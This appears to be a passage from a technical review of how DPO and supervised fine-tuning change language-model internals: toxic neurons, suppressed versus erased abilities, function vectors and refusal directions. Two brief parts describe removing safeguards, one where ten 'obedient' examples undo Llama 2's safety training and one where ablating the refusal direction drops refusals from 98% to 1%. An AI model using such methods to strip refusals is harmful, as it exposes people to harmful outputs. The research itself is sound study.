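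The effects did not add up here either. When Shportko and colleagues amplified features of the tuned model together with shared ones, the best gain with fewer than ten features was 35.0 points, below the 65.0 from one feature alone. They suspect that the features' directions overlap and interfere with each other when amplified.

The crosscoder also changed the model's performance. Replacing the tuned model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, without amplifying anything, raised the share of valid tools from 19% to 50% on average. The same procedure raised the base model's share from 0% to 7%, apparently because the shared dictionary had encoded some of the tuned model's tool use. In a study of forgetting, an ability could therefore seem to have survived tuning when the crosscoder had supplied part of it. A fair experiment would compare its results with both the original score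 and the score after reconstruction alone.

Amplifying the features found only in the base model had no effect because the crosscoder, by design, sets their directions to zero in the tuned model, so the formula adds nothing. Shportko and colleagues use this comparison only to check their code. To test whether such a feature accounts for a lost ability, a researcher would have to add its base direction, $d_j^{\text{base}}$, to the tuned model's activations and compare the recovery with that from random directions of the same length.

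## What does DPO do to the neurons behind a behaviour it discourages?

Most of the circuit and crosscoder experiments described so far concern abilities that training added. The most detailed neuron-level studies of a behaviour that preference fine-tuning took away are about toxic text, such as insults and swearing. This deliberate loss is easier to study than an unexpected one, such as a tuned model getting worse at translation, because researchers know in advance which behaviour should disappear. They can build training data that targets it and look for the neurons involved before training starts.

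In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and Meta's Llama-2-7B. They concluded that the neurons behind the toxic text were still there but had mostly stopped firing. Lee later worked with Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) on *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which tested this explanation on GPT-2 medium and three newer models and found that these neurons account for only a small part of the drop in toxicity.

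### Finding the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues started with a linear probe. They ran 561,808 comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic through the model and averaged the last layer's residual stream over the tokens of each comment. They then fitted a vector $w$ that separates the two kinds of comment. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments held back for testing.

Since $w$ is a direction in the residual stream, it can be compared with whatever the neurons add to the stream. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

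$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=\phi(k_i\cdot h)$$

The key vector $k_i$ holds neuron $i$'s input weights, $\phi$ is the non-linear function, $m_i$ is the activation, and the value vector $v_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds. If $v_i$ points the same way as $w$, the neuron pushes the model towards toxic text whenever it fires. The team selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors had the highest cosine similarity with $w$.

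To see what these neurons do, the researchers identified the tokens that each value vector makes more likely. One neuron in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium promotes swear words, while one in layer 12 promotes milder terms such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant". The researchers also subtracted some of these vectors from the last layer while the model was generating text. On 1,199 prompts chosen because they provoke extremely toxic continuations, an automatic toxicity detector gave GPT-2 medium an average score of 0.453 without any subtraction. Subtracting a multiple of $w$ lowered the score to 0.245, and subtracting a multiple of the layer-19 neuron's value vector lowered it to 0.305.

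So these directions affect the output. But subtracting them at the last layer cancels toxic content regardless of which component added it, and therefore doesn't measure how much any one neuron contributed.

### Training against toxicity

Lee and colleagues built their preference data by using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and generating 24,576 pairs of continuations. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, with the most probable token chosen at every step. The rejected one came from PPLM, a method that adjusts a model's activations during writing to give the text a chosen attribute. PPLM needs a classifier to recognise that attribute, so the team used their toxicity probe. The continuations in each pair therefore came from similar sources and differed mainly in toxicity, which made the data much cleaner than ordinary preference data.

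Training stopped after about 6,700 pairs, when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. The team measured toxicity and two signs of general quality, perplexity and F1 score. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The F1 score measures the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones, so higher is better.

| Model | Toxicity before → after | Perplexity before → after | F1 before → after |
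|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 → 0.208 | 21.7 → 23.3 | 0.193 → 0.195 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.359 → 0.138 | 6.1 → 6.6 | 0.227 → 0.194 |

As a side effect, DPO lowered Llama-2's F1 score by about 15%. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the original Llama-2 reduced toxicity to 0.171 and left F1 at 0.225, so a large cut in toxicity doesn't have to lower F1 this much. The paper doesn't trace the F1 loss to any component.

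### An offset that keeps neurons from firing

DPO barely changed the weights. Every parameter, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. Yet the most toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium were much less active on the same prompts.

Lee and colleagues explain this by a change in what reaches those neurons. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the residual streams of the tuned and original models just before a toxic neuron's MLP. The neuron's key vector is practically unchanged, so its new activation is

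$$m_i=\phi(k_i\cdot h+k_i\cdot\delta).$$

The team calls $\delta$ an offset. If $k_i\cdot\delta$ is negative enough, the sum drops below zero and the neuron stops firing. At layer 19, the offset moved the residual stream in a consistent direction across prompts, and the swearing neuron fired less often.

The offset is the sum of thousands of tiny changes in earlier layers. Most value vectors in the layers leading up to layer 19 shifted in the direction opposite to $\delta$, but these shifts still move the stream towards $\delta$ because most neurons in GPT-2 medium have slightly negative activations at any moment. This happens because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives a small negative output for a negative input instead of zero. If a neuron has an activation of $-0.05$ and training changes its value vector by $\Delta v$, its contribution to the stream changes by $-0.05\,\Delta v$,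 which points in the opposite direction to $\Delta v$.

This account fits the measurements, but the team could have tested it more directly. They observed that activations fell along with toxicity. A stronger test would add only the offset to the original model, once with the toxic neurons free to respond and once with their activations held fixed, and compare the toxicity scores. Lee and colleagues also found that the toxic behaviour could be recovered in both models, which suggests that DPO suppressed it rather than erased it. But DPO could have suppressed it in many ways, so this finding doesn't confirm that the offset was responsible.

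In Llama-2, the details were different. Its MLPs are gated, which means that each activation is a product of two terms:

$$m_i=\phi(k_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)$$

where $u_i$ is a second vector of input weights. Both terms fell for the most toxic neurons, so these neurons again went quiet, but the team didn't find the pattern of opposed shifts in earlier layers. That may say more about the pattern than about the offset. The second term can be positive or negative, so idle neurons in a gated model don't all have activations of the same sign. Yang and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-2 medium's neurons had negative average activations, compared with about 50% in three gated models. An offset built from small changes to value vectors would then need about half of them to shift along $\delta$ and half against it. Still, the full offset account currently rests on one small model from 2019.

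Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights changed so little because DPO penalises drift from the reference model. They contrast this with a 2023 study by Jain and others, in which ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced concentrated changes in late layers. But the penalty applies to the model's output probabilities, and only indirectly to its weights. The training was also short, with about 1,700 updates (6,700 pairs at four per update), and the learning rate was only one millionth. The optimiser typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so a weight pushed the same way every time would move by only about 0.002. Settings like these would probably leave the weights nearly unchanged under many other training objectives too.

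### How much of the reduction comes from toxic neurons?

The paper challenging this account has gone through several versions, and its estimate of how much of the toxicity reduction comes from deactivated toxic neurons has changed. The first version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), attributed 31.8% of the reduction to them. It also found that DPO increased the activity of "anti-toxic" neurons, whose value vectors point away from toxicity. An intermediate version, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, put the share at 4.9%, and the latest version gives a range of 2.5% to 24% across four models.

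Shares such as the first two come from projecting each neuron's change onto the probe. For neuron $i$, the calculation is

$$\Delta_i=\left(m_i^{\text{base}}v_i^{\text{base}}-m_i^{\text{tuned}}v_i^{\text{tuned}}\right)\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where the activations are averages over the toxic prompts and the first 20 tokens that the model writes after each. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron now adds less in the toxic direction. To get the toxic neurons' share, one adds up their $\Delta_i$ and divides by the total reduction.

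That total can include only the neurons that reduce the projection, or it can be the net change after subtracting the increases from other neurons. Suppose that the neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ reduce the projection by 50 units, and that toxic neurons supply 10 of those. Their share is 20%. If the remaining neurons increase the projection by 40 units, the net reduction is only 10, and the toxic neurons' share becomes 100%. Opposing changes were common in the four models of the latest version, where between 52% and 58% of neurons reduced their projection and the rest increased it. A share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total it uses.

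Projection also measures only what neurons add along one direction, not whether the text becomes less toxic. For their latest figures, Yang and colleagues used activation patching instead. They ran the original model with the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with the probe set to their averages in the tuned model, then scored the resulting text with another automatic toxicity detector. The neurons' share is the drop in the score divided by the drop from DPO. The table also shows the result for a much larger set of neurons, which they divided into four groups.

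| Model | Toxicity before → after DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 | 117% |

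The result for the toxic neurons is evidence against the view that DPO works mainly by silencing them, especially in Llama and Gemma. It doesn't make them irrelevant, since in GPT-2 medium 256 of the 98,304 MLP neurons (0.26%) account for 24% of the effect. The paper doesn't report results for random sets of 256 neurons, which would show how unusual that share is.

The neurons behind the discouraged behaviour may also have been less active before DPO than the offset account assumes. In GPT-2 medium, most of the 100 neurons most aligned with the probe had slightly negative average activations both before and after DPO. These averages can be misleading, because a neuron that fires strongly just before a swear word and is otherwise idle could average close to zero. Patching such neurons with average activations may give inaccurate estimates of their effects for the same reason.

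### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues sort every neuron whose projection onto the toxic direction fell during DPO into four groups, based on whether its value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its average activation was positive or negative before DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group contains about a quarter of the neurons. In GPT-2 medium, the two groups with negative activations contain 90% of them, and the group that includes the active toxic neurons contains only 7%.

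Neurons that point towards toxicity became less active, and neurons that point away from it became more active. Patching all four groups into the original model reproduced 85% to 121% of DPO's effect. The figure can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity. The team concludes that DPO works through small shifts across most of the network.

The evidence for the four groups is weaker than these percentages suggest. Sorting neurons by two yes-or-no questions always produces four groups, so finding the same four in every model isn't evidence about how DPO works. The directions of the shifts also follow from how the groups are defined. If a neuron's value vector points towards toxicity and hardly changes, the neuron can add less in that direction only if its activation falls.

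The drop in toxicity from patching the groups is also unsurprising, because the team selected neurons that had moved away from toxicity. Even if DPO had changed activations at random, about half of the neurons would have moved that way, and patching only those would probably have made the text less toxic. Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random, and the correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was at most 0.004 in all four models. The paper does not patch all MLP neurons at once or compare the result with random shifts of the same size. Doing both would be a fairer test, because DPO changed all of the neurons.

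In Mistral, projections predicted effects poorly. The roughly 70,000 active neurons that point towards toxicity form one of the two groups with the largest total reduction in projection. Patching all of them lowered the toxicity score only from 0.507 to 0.502, while patching the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it to 0.455.

Yang and colleagues also tried to imitate DPO without any training. They ranked neurons by how closely their value vectors matched the probe and shifted the activations of the top 55% by 1%, down for neurons that point towards toxicity and up for those that point away:

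$$m_i^{\text{edited}}=m_i-0.01\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i\cdot w)\,|m_i|$$

This edit matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, which is good evidence that many tiny shifts can remove most of the toxic text if they all push the same way. But DPO's own shifts don't all push the same way, so DPO may reduce toxicity differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit also lowered the F1 score from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO lowered it only to 0.221.

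### Where the two accounts differ

Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both find that DPO leaves the value vectors almost unchanged and works through small changes spread over many neurons. They also agree that the model keeps its capacity to produce toxic text, but they disagree about how the small changes make its output less toxic. Lee and colleagues argue that the changes stop a few toxic neurons from firing, while Yang and colleagues argue that the shifted contributions of ordinary neurons add up to a less toxic output directly.

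DPO can make toxic output less likely both by keeping toxic neurons from firing and by bypassing them, even in the same model. An offset that keeps a neuron in layer 19 from firing stays in the residual stream through the last layer, where it can also make toxic tokens less likely without involving that neuron. The patching results suggest that this second route, or others that bypass the toxic neurons, accounts for most of the effect in all four models. In GPT-2 medium, where the original claim was strongest, about a quarter of the effect still seems to go through the toxic neurons.

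### What the probe counts as toxic

Both accounts identify toxic neurons with a probe trained on one collection of labelled comments. When the researchers translate the probe vectors into tokens, most of the top results are swear words, so a threat or a polite but vicious insult may use quite different neurons. The vectors are also somewhat noisy. The top tokens for Llama-3.1-8B include "kommen", German for "come", and the meaningless fragment "iyah".

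Lee and colleagues also used the probe to generate the rejected continuations, and Yang and colleagues trained on pairs made by the same method. Both teams therefore trained their models to avoid text that one particular classifier labels toxic, then used the same kind of classifier to choose which neurons to examine. This makes the training more likely to match the chosen neurons than if people had judged which text was toxic. The final toxicity scores are less affected because they come from separate detectors.

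A single direction may also be too simple to represent toxicity. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues extracted the three main directions from the 128 most toxic value vectors, which correspond to strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. When they compared all the model's value vectors with these directions, 74.7% pointed towards at least one and away from at least one other. Because of this inconsistency, they went back to the single probe.

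That percentage is almost exactly what chance would produce. If a separate coin toss decided the sign of a neuron's alignment with each direction, the three signs would all match for 25% of neurons and disagree for the other 75%. For most neurons, the label "toxic" or "anti-toxic" therefore probably reflects only the sign of a very small number, which a slightly different probe could reverse. The few hundred neurons most aligned with the probe are a more robust category, so the finding that they explain only part of DPO's effect depends less on the exact probe than the grouping of the other neurons does.

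### From an intended loss to an unintended one

Yang and colleagues expect to find similar neuron groups when DPO trains models on other two-sided distinctions, such as biased and unbiased text, but they haven't tested this. Extending the result to abilities that nobody meant to remove is more speculative, because nothing in the training data discourages them.

They did measure one such loss, in Llama-3.1-8B. DPO raised the model's log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, so its perplexity on ordinary text more than doubled. Patching the four groups of neurons into the original model produced most of the reduction in toxicity without changing perplexity. Patching in the neurons that had moved towards toxicity raised log perplexity to 2.64, nearly as high as DPO did. In this model, the intended change and the damage therefore seem to involve different neurons.

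This result is only tentative so far. The team ran the second patch to check their toxicity measure, not to locate damage. The same patch hardly affected perplexity in Gemma and Mistral, although DPO had raised it in both. In GPT-2 medium, the patch raised perplexity far more than DPO did. The averages used for patching also come from toxic prompts, while the perplexity test uses Wikipedia text.

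To extend the offset account to an ability such as translation, researchers would first need to identify the components the original model uses for it. Toxicity is unusually easy to study this way because a single direction captures much of it and individual neurons promote the relevant words. Translation also depends on attention heads, so finding a translation direction and the neurons aligned with it wouldn't be enough.

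They would then have to show that preference training shifts the residual stream on translation prompts, not just on prompts like those in the training data, and that this shift disrupts the components in question. Patching those components should then recover more of the lost accuracy than patching matched random sets of components. If an offset caused the loss, adding the same offset to the original model should also make its translations worse. Finally, these results would have to hold for ordinary preference data, in which the two answers differ in length, style and content as well as in the quality developers care about.

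## Is a forgotten ability erased, or only no longer used?

When a tuned model fails at something the base model could do, the ability may have been suppressed or erased. If it was suppressed, the model still has the internal mechanisms for it but no longer uses them, as seems to happen when DPO reduces toxic text. If it was erased, those mechanisms are gone. A benchmark can give the same score in both cases, but the difference matters to engineers because a suppressed ability may return with a new prompt or a little training, while the model has to learn an erased one again.

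The two explanations predict different results in three tests:

| Test | If the ability is suppressed | If the ability is erased |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the tuned model | Reads the relevant information about as well as in the base model | Does no better than on a model that never had the ability |
| Restoring base-model activations | Restoring an early signal is enough, because later components can still act on it | Only restoring the missing component's output, or something after it, helps |
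| Relearning | Takes far fewer steps than in a model that never had the ability | Takes about as many steps |

Real cases can fall in between, because fine-tuning may destroy one part of a circuit and leave the rest idle.

### Why fast relearning is weak evidence

Researchers often test how quickly a model relearns an ability, because this requires no knowledge of the model's internals. But some abilities are easy, and a model that never had them would learn them quickly too. A related ability can also speed up learning. A model that has lost French but kept English may learn French quickly because the two languages have a lot in common, even if its French was erased. The right comparison is with how quickly a similar model that never had the ability learns it.

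Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of a French word from 50% to 1%. In the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, the word now trails by about 4.6. If training continues until the probability is one in a million, the gap grows to 13.8. Retraining then has to close a gap three times as large, even if the model's French ability is intact.

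### Accounts in which the ability survives

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked for lost abilities in small transformers whose training they fully controlled. They first trained the models to count how often a given letter appears in a string, and in some runs that letter was almost always "a". They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers to count "b", so the results are evidence about SFT. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper.

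These models soon became bad at counting "a". After fine-tuning at the lower of two learning rates, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and damaged the new one. A linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from the activations. The probe did worse on models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining and were fine-tuned at the higher learning rate, which suggests that some of the ability was really lost in those models.

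Jain and colleagues then retrained the models to count "a". Models that had often counted "b" in pretraining succeeded within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so needed about 3,000. A control that had learned to count only "b" took 4,500 steps and needed the higher learning rate. The surviving mechanism therefore reduced the number of steps by only about a third for models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining.

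The team repeated the experiment with models that write short children's stories, and used three methods to stop them from writing plot twists. After two of the methods, between 31% and 69% of stories still contained a twist, so there was less to recover. The third method lowered the share to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never been trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. Each percentage in this comparison may come from as few as 16 stories, since all but one match multiples of one-sixteenth. The training loss is better evidence that the ability survived, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

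A model may also keep an ability but apply a different one to the prompt. In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a version of this idea, the task inference hypothesis, which attributes forgetting to conflicts between the processes a model uses for different tasks.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, describe a case in which Llama 2 seemed to lose its safety training after fine-tuning on only ten examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant. A little more training restored the old performance. They argue that such drops often reflect a loss of "task alignment", roughly the model's way of applying what it knows to a given task, rather than a loss of knowledge. In their experiments on synthetic data, the first steps of training on a new task undid the alignment with the old one. Changes in the bottom layers contributed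 heavily to this, and freezing those layers reduced the forgetting. The safety case suggests that the ability survived, because ten examples are unlikely to overwrite much. But a model without any safety training might learn to refuse just as quickly, so this test, like any relearning test, needs such a model as a control.

### Function vectors

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a similar idea by intervening on activations. They used SFT to train four chat models on one task after another. These models had already been through preference fine-tuning, so the forgetting came from the later SFT.

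A function vector summarises what a model does when a prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms. To compute it, the team recorded each attention head's average output at the last token of such prompts. They then scrambled the answers in the examples, inserted one head's average output, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs $\bar h_{lk}$ of the ten heads with the largest effects:

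$$\theta_T=\sum_{(l,k)\in\mathcal{S}}\bar h_{lk}$$

where $\mathcal S$ contains those heads, identified by layer $l$ and head number $k$. In this account, the model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on two factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\int P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

$P(\theta\mid x)$ describes which task the prompt activates, and $P(y\mid x,\theta)$ describes how well the model performs that task. Jiang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly changes which task the prompt activates.

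Their best evidence is that they recovered part of the lost performance without any training. HellaSwag is a test in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage. Adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag to the tuned model's activations raised its score by 7.3 points on average in one experiment. Subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned also helped, in one case raising the score from 39.5 to 49.1. These results are for the best of five layers, so some of the gain may be luck. A random vector of the same length, also tried at five layers, would be a useful baseline.

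Some scores also recovered during later training on other tasks. In one sequence of tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original value, then rose to 122% after training on two more tasks. If the earlier training had erased the ability, the later training would probably not have brought it back.

Other results are harder to interpret. After a sequence of classification tasks, the same model's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without worked examples. With five examples, it fell from 59.0 to 24.2, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a distorted link between the examples and the task they activate. But learning from examples in the prompt is itself an ability, and the training may have damaged the mechanism behind it. Restoring only part of a score also doesn't show whether the rest of the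 ability was erased or is only no longer used.

### Output changes first, representations later

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked suppression and erasure in the same training run. They found both, with erasure coming much later. They studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not preference fine-tuning.

They trained a small transformer with 12.6 million parameters on an artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model. In the main experiment, each sentence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. At each level, a symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so every sentence has only one correct reading. The language contains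 about 11 trillion sentences, far too many for the model to memorise.

After a million steps of pretraining, the team deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level. They then continued ordinary next-token training on sentences that used only the remaining rules, without explicitly penalising the deleted ones.

To measure behaviour, Luo and colleagues had the model write sentences and counted how often it used deleted rules. The share was one half before fine-tuning. To measure representations, they replaced part of a sentence with a deleted synonym, which leaves the meaning unchanged, and compared the model's activations before and after:

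$$q=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is the version with the synonym, and $\hat h$ is the final activation vector with each of its $d$ numbers standardised. $q$ is close to 1 if the model still treats the two expressions as equivalent. For comparison, the team measured $q$ after substituting a symbol with a different meaning.

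The deleted rules almost disappeared from the model's output early in fine-tuning, starting with the rules closest to the tokens. But $q$ stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. A linear probe fitted only to kept rules could also identify the symbols behind deleted rules until much later.

A probe might read information that the model doesn't use, so Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model used it. They gave the model sentences whose earlier parts contained deleted rules but whose last token followed the kept ones. To predict that token well, the model had to interpret expressions that it no longer wrote. Its predictions were almost as good as theoretically possible until $q$ started to fall, and then they got worse. The model therefore still used the surviving representations for most of the period after suppression.

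The time needed to suppress a rule grew with its level $\ell$ in the hierarchy:

$$t_\ell\propto m_{\mathrm{keep}}^{\ell/2}$$

where $m_{\mathrm{keep}}$ is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three kept rules, suppression at the top level takes about five times as long as at the bottom. Rules higher up have a weaker statistical connection to any single token, so deleting them changes the next-token probabilities less and gives training a weaker signal. Luo and colleagues can justify this argument only for the bottom level. A simplified linear model reproduced the timing there but was too slow at higher levels, so they leave the full explanation open.

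### Why noise takes longer to do damage

Luo and colleagues attribute the later loss to random drift. Each training step uses a small batch of sentences, so the update contains noise as well as a consistent push. Their optimiser, Adam, scales updates so that each one moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If every update pushes the weight the same way, it moves by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels out. The sum of $t$ random steps typically grows only as $\sqrt t$, so the weight moves by about $\eta\sqrt t$. The time needed to move a distance $c$ is therefore

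$$t_{\text{push}}\approx\frac{c}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{c^2}{\eta^2}.$$

Tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and the loss of representations nine times as fast. Results at three learning rates, from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$, followed this pattern. Late in training, the model's distance from its pretrained weights also grew approximately as $\sqrt t$. A lower learning rate therefore keeps an ability hidden but intact for longer, relative to the time suppression takes.

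The later decay might instead have happened because training kept making the deleted rules less likely. To check this, the team removed a token from the loss once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one, which is the point where it is about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. The deleted-rule rate then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

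Two changes to the training altered the drift. Weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero, while the other method pulls them towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$:

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta,\qquad\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\lambda\,(\theta_0-\theta)$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of both weight decay and the pull towards the old weights, and each takes around $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to have its full effect. When that was shorter than the time noise took to erase the representations, weight decay made the model lose them sooner. A pull towards the old weights delayed this, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither method changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules. Suppression requires only a small change in the weights, which the training signal maintains against the pull, but the signal does not maintain random drift.

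The team also retrained the model on the full grammar from different points in fine-tuning. Relearning became slower while the linear probe was still almost perfectly accurate, so deeper suppression can slow relearning before any representation is lost. Between the two timescales, the model relearned the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them from scratch. A new model learned the bottom level within very few steps, while the tuned model always took longer because it had to undo the suppression. Looking only at that level could therefore suggest that the model had lost a rule it still represented. This experiment used a single training run.

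Prompting could mislead in the same way. When Luo and colleagues started a sentence using deleted rules, the model processed them correctly but completed the sentence almost entirely with kept ones. So if a prompt fails to bring back an ability, that is not evidence that the ability was erased.

### When a bilingual model loses French

A similar sequence occurred in natural language, but much faster. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched randomly between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from the model's output well before step 100. The model's activations for real French sentences started to resemble those for the same sentences with most of the words shuffled only after about 100 steps.

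The model's use of French passages changed at the same point. Before then, a relevant French passage helped it predict the next sentence as much as a relevant English one did. Afterwards, a relevant French passage helped hardly more than unrelated French text.

The relearning test used a model trained only on English as a control. After 100 steps of English fine-tuning, the model that had known French recovered it almost immediately. After 1,000 steps, it needed nearly as much retraining as the control, although both learned French faster than a model with random weights. Knowing English therefore explains much of the speed at which a model can learn French, and without the control, researchers would have mistaken that speed for surviving knowledge of French.

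This suggests that erasure can happen sooner than the artificial-language experiment implies. One thousand steps used about 33 million tokens, or 1% of the pretraining data. The team found similar results for English and Turkish, which have less in common. But it used only one learning rate for this fine-tuning, so the experiment shows the order of events without testing the inverse-square law. When the team trained two code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use only certain formatting styles, the two timescales were distinct only in some cases.

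Preference fine-tuning may also behave differently because it teaches new behaviour as well as narrowing the old. When Luo and colleagues replaced a set of grammar rules with new ones, the model's predictions first became cruder and then slowly improved as it learned the new structure. In such cases, updates in a consistent direction could change the representations long before noise does.

### What survives in released models

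In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that abilities had survived in finished models. They compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with SFT-only versions and with the official "Instruct" versions, which had been through every training stage. The SFT-only versions came from separate projects, so a difference between them and the Instruct models doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

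For factual knowledge, the team patched activations from true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" into runs on false ones such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and measured how far this shifted the model towards answering "TRUE". Activations at the city, the country and the last token had the largest effect in both base and tuned models. Across seven sets of statements, the maps of these effects for Llama's base and Instruct models had correlations of 0.98 or higher. These figures probably overstate the similarity, because the team set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so many positions match automatically. At one position, the two models differed by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

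Activations patched from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, but activations patched the other way often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the tuned models can still use the old representations of facts and have also developed new ones. This fits suppression better than erasure, since the tuned models' later layers could still use what the base model supplied. But the tuned models mostly handled these statements well, so the result is only weak evidence about facts that a model can no longer recall.

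The internal representation of truth also survived. Du and colleagues calculated a truthfulness direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. A probe built on Llama's base model classified the Instruct model's activations almost as well as the Instruct model's own probe, and sometimes better. On statements about cities, the base model's probe scored 95.9% and the Instruct model's own probe scored 94.7%. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also flipped the tuned models' answers as effectively as their own directions did, so the tuned models still respond to it.

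Refusal changed more. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. Removing the Instruct model's own direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. The result was similar for Gemma-2-9B, where refusals fell from 98% to 0% with the model's own direction removed and to 87% with the base model's removed. Du and colleagues say that this holds for Qwen-1.5-0.5B too, but there removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the model's own. How much post-training changes the refusal direction seems to depend on the model.

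The last comparison concerned confidence. Entropy neurons sit in the last MLP layer and change how confident a model is while hardly affecting which token it prefers. They add a large vector that favours almost no token over another, and the rescaling step that follows then shrinks all the logits together. To find these neurons, the team took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights $w$ and selected the ten with the lowest

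$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{W_U\,w}{\lVert W_U\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final activation into logits and $\lVert W_U\rVert$ contains the length of each of its rows. In five comparisons between base and tuned models, 8 to 10 of the ten entropy neurons were the same, and their weights had barely changed. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

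This result makes it unlikely that changes in the neurons' weights cause the poor calibration that often follows preference fine-tuning. The neurons could still contribute, because the team compared their weights but not how strongly they fired. Earlier layers could make a neuron more or less active even if its own weights stayed the same, as the toxicity experiments showed. Researchers could test this by measuring the neurons' activations and patching them from the base model into the tuned one.

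### Is anything really lost?

The view that fine-tuning only hides abilities relies heavily on probes, which can detect information that the model no longer uses. In Jain and colleagues' counting models, pruning rather than the probe showed that the old skill still worked. Without such a test, a probe could succeed even if fine-tuning had damaged the part of the model that once used the information. That damage would leave a user without the ability, just as complete erasure would.

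Long or aggressive training can also erase an ability that gentler training would only suppress. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found this in machine unlearning, which deliberately trains a model to forget chosen material. Performance collapsed at both high and low learning rates, so the scores alone couldn't show whether the loss was reversible. When retrained, models unlearned at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ or less recovered well, but those unlearned at $3\times10^{-5}$ recovered poorly. Before retraining began, the researchers could predict how well a model would recover from how far its activations had moved.

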